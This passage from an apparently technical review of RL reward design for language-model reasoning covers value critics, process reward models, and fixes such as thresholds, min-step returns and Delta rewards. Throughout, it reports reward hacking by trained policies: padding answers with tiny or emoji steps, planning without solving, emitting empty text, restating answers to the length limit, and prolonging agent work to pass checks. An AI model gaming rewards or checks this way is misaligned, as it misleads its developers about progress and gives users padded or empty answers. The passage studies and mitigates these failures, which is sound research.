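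Li and colleagues estimated the bias from 512 rollouts with known outcomes. They sorted the answers into ten groups by length and measured how far each group's average value lay from the overall average, separately for correct and incorrect answers. The mean of those two differences is the correction $b(\ell)$ for an answer of length $\ell$. This keeps the gap in value between correct and incorrect answers. The final reward also has a threshold $\tau$:

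$$\hat r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V_\psi(x,y) - b(\ell) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5215, the share of answers with a reward of 1 equals the share that the verifier accepted. The reward and the verifier agreed on 93.4% of the 512 rollouts.

To find out what the threshold contributes, Li and colleagues also trained policies on the corrected value without it. They varied the size of the correction, measured as a percentage of the gap in value between correct and incorrect answers:

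| Correction | Change in answer length | Highest score on AIME 2026 (%) | Final score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2 | 16.2 |

The shared starting policy scored 21.2%, and PPO with the verifier peaked at 25.0%. The policy with the largest correction passed PPO, then fell below its starting score. Li and colleagues estimated that policy's peak at 25.7% after adjusting for the exaggeration that comes from picking the best of many noisy evaluations, compared with 21.4% to 22.7% for runs with the threshold.

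The decline in the 56% run would have been hard to notice from the reward, because the average value stayed within 0.075 of the true accuracy on training problems. Verbatim repetition was rare, and the randomness of the policy's choices hardly changed. But the average number of times the policy restated its answer rose from 1.8 to 67.9 per response. By the end, 97% of its responses reached the length limit.

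The threshold stops this drift because value above it adds no reward. Three runs with both the threshold and a length correction lasted between 310 and 378 steps, and average answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value. The length correction is needed too, because with the threshold alone, answers became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points.

The thresholded policy averaged 41.1% over four benchmarks, about the same as the 41.8% for PPO with a verifier. But both scored only slightly higher than the policy they started from, and three of the four benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so both gains could be due to chance.

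On the training problems, the verifier's acceptance rate rose only from about 52% to between 53% and 54%. The share of answers with a reward of 1 began at most one percentage point above that rate and ended about five points above it, so most of the apparent improvement was false. The critic ranked answers as well as before, but the fixed threshold now let through more wrong ones. Using the verifier for a random half of the rollouts reduced the final gap to 1.3 points.

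### What can a critic know early in an answer?

A critic can look accurate on unfinished answers by recognising which problems are easy. Li and colleagues cut 1,024 rollouts at different lengths and tested how often the frozen critic gave a higher value to a rollout that later succeeded than to one that failed. The third column makes this comparison only between attempts at the same problem:

| Tokens seen | Any two rollouts (%) | Same problem (%) | Variation in value between problems (%) |
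| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 95.8 | 52.6 | 99.6 |
| 512 | 96.1 | 47.7 | 99.4 |
| 1,024 | 96.7 | 60.0 | 98.2 |
| 2,048 | 96.7 | 64.7 | 95.5 |
| 3,072 | 96.9 | 73.5 | 92.4 |
| 4,096 | 97.6 | 83.6 | 90.5 |
| 5,120 | 97.9 | 84.3 | 90.4 |

After 256 tokens, the critic correctly ranks 96% of pairs of rollouts, but it does little better than guessing when both are attempts at the same problem. Nearly all the variation in its values comes from problem difficulty. It gets better at comparing attempts at the same problem as more of the reasoning appears, and not only because it can see the final answer. Among attempts that had used 4,096 tokens without reaching an answer, it was still right 84.4% of the time. Only 46 of the 128 problems had both successful and failed attempts, so the same-problem percentages are approximate.

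For early tokens, such a critic is useful as a baseline but poor at assigning credit. Subtracting its value from the final score adjusts for the problem's difficulty, and the final score still determines whether the attempt gets positive or negative weights. If each token's weight were only the change in value, the weights on the first 500 or so tokens would show almost nothing about which attempt had started better. Using the value itself, as DVPO does, would weight early tokens mainly by how easy the problem is. Huang and colleagues haven't tested their value model in this way, and it may behave differently on chat prompts, where an early mistake can be easier to spot.

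The near-chance results may occur because early tokens have little effect, not because the critic misses something. Suppose that after 512 tokens, half the attempts at a problem have a 55% chance of success and the other half 45%. Even a perfect critic would rank a successful attempt above a failed one only 55% of the time. But the reasoning critic in *Bringing Value Models Back* ranked continuations better than an ordinary critic did, so at least some ordinary critics miss differences that can be detected from the text.

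### Collecting step rewards without solving the problem

Another kind of dense feedback comes from a process reward model (PRM), a network that scores each step of a solution for correctness. A PRM doesn't predict the final score, so a correct but useless step can score well. Adding up the step scores then rewards the policy for writing more such steps.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, measured the damage with PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training with a verifier alone raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added a process reward model's score for every step, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data and kept falling. The policy had learned to write many tiny steps, some only a single word or emoji, and one such answer scored a total of 146. In their main training settings,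 a correct final answer earned 5 and each step up to 1, so six well-rated steps could earn more than a correct answer.

Summing step scores can also reward the policy for never attempting a solution. Suppose a plan has three steps that score +1 each. The solution takes four more steps, each scoring +1 if the attempt is right and −1 if it is wrong, and 40% of attempts are right. Stopping after the plan scores 3, while attempting the solution scores $3 + 0.4 \times 4 - 0.6 \times 4 = 2.2$ on average.

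*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on summed step scores made planning steps more likely and wrong solution steps less likely, until the policy mostly planned without solving. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding verifier rewards for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

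Their remedy replaces the sum with the lowest score. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$, $n$ the number of steps and $w$ the worst step, then the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

With this rule, extra reasoning steps can no longer increase the return without limit, and a wrong step lowers the return of every step before it. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and needed about 30% as many steps as verifier-only training to reach the same accuracy. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% with step scores alone and 48.3% with the verifier alone, but the five scores behind the first figure average 48.3%, so the two methods tied.

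Combining step scores with verifier rewards for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%, a 5-point gain. Almost all of that gain comes from AMC 2023, where the combined method solved nine more of the 40 problems. The combination also scored about 2 to 4 points higher with two other base models.

Using the lowest step score as the return delays the exploit but doesn't remove its cause. In the example above, a plan with no solution has a lowest score of +1, while an attempt averages −0.2, so the policy still earns more reward by stopping after the plan. In every run that used step scores alone, the policy eventually found a shortcut of this kind. In one run, at training step 270, the step rewards rose while accuracy dropped sharply. Answers shrank to empty text or phrases such as "Thank you", which the PRM rated highly because it could not detect that nothing would follow. Adding verifier rewards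 on a tenth of the problems kept the combined method stable.

### Rewards whose sum cannot grow

Gao and colleagues limited the total reward instead. If $p_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, their Delta rule gives step $k$ a reward of $p_k - p_{k+1}$. The exceptions are the second-to-last step, which gets its full score, and the last step, which receives only the verifier's reward. The step rewards from step $k$ onwards then add up to $p_k$, so padding with extra steps doesn't increase the total. Delta brought accuracy back to 30.7%. A second rule, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero, so steps that score above the threshold get no reward and steps that score below it get a negative one. Using both rules together gave 31.4%, less than a percentage point above using the verifier alone.

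Delta still isn't potential-based shaping, so the policy can learn to prefer steps that the PRM overrates, though it can't gain reward by adding more of them. The extra rewards from a step onwards add up to $p_k$, which depends on what the policy writes in that step. With potential-based shaping, the extra rewards from a token onwards add up to minus the potential of the prefix before it, which the next token can't affect. In the plan example, both choices would then lose the same amount, and the solution attempt would get the higher total reward because only it can earn the verifier's reward.

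Another way to limit the harm is to phase out the process rewards. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with both process rewards and a reward for the result. When the process rewards had a fixed weight, they kept rising after update 30 while the result reward fell. The agent continued to call tools and gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented most of the damage. The resulting policy scored 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for training on the result reward alone, so the early process rewards brought little measurable gain.

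Even credit for correct work before a mistake can reward delay. *Cliff* (2026) studies a method that identifies the first mistake in a wrong answer. The tokens before the mistake can receive a share $c$ of the credit $A$ given to tokens in correct answers, minus a baseline $b$. If $L$ tokens come before the mistake, their total is

$$L\,(cA - b).$$

When $cA$ exceeds $b$, a wrong answer scores higher if its mistake comes later. With the values in *Cliff*, preventing this requires a share close to zero, and the main experiments use exactly zero. Preventing it isn't always desirable, because a longer correct beginning may be real progress, though only a judge that can distinguish reasoning from padding can tell whether it is.

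### Would a single score have failed too?

We can test whether per-token feedback caused a failure by giving every token the same weight, based on the answer's total reward, and checking whether the failure remains. The collapse Yuan and colleagues described disappears in this test. GRPO, which assigns no values to unfinished prefixes, improved steadily on the same problems, so the faulty critic caused the collapse.

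RFPO's drift remained when Li and colleagues repeated the run with the 56% correction but gave each answer one weight relative to its group, as GRPO does. The policy peaked at 28.3% and ended at 15.8%, with almost every answer cut off at the length limit. The fault lay in the score for the finished answer, and a reward model can have the same fault. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found a strong positive correlation between reward and length. *ODIN* (2024) treats length as a sign that a policy is exploiting its reward model, and trains a reward model that separates length from content. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a penalty during reward-model training to weaken such misleading correlations, and reports better results than subtracting a fixed penalty for length.

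Answer length can drift even when the score is correct. The original version of GRPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, which is the answer's total weight divided by its length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) points out that tokens therefore get a larger positive weight in shorter correct answers and a smaller negative weight in longer wrong ones. With a total weight of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Wrong answers therefore tend to get longer.

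Summed step scores also fail this test, because giving the whole sum at the last token would leave the same answers with the highest total. This can happen in practice, as it did with Yang and colleagues' terminal agent. Its reward, given once at the end, was the number of automated checks that the finished work passed, divided by 20. In runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, the agent prolonged its work to pass more checks, and the number of turns grew out of control. The larger model didn't have the same growth under that reward.

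A verifier can also mislead the policy. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs with both step scores and a verifier, the policy began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The verifier gave them full reward, and training collapsed within five gradient steps. Removing the reward from answers flagged by a repetition detector hardly helped, because the policy soon repeated itself in ways the detector missed.
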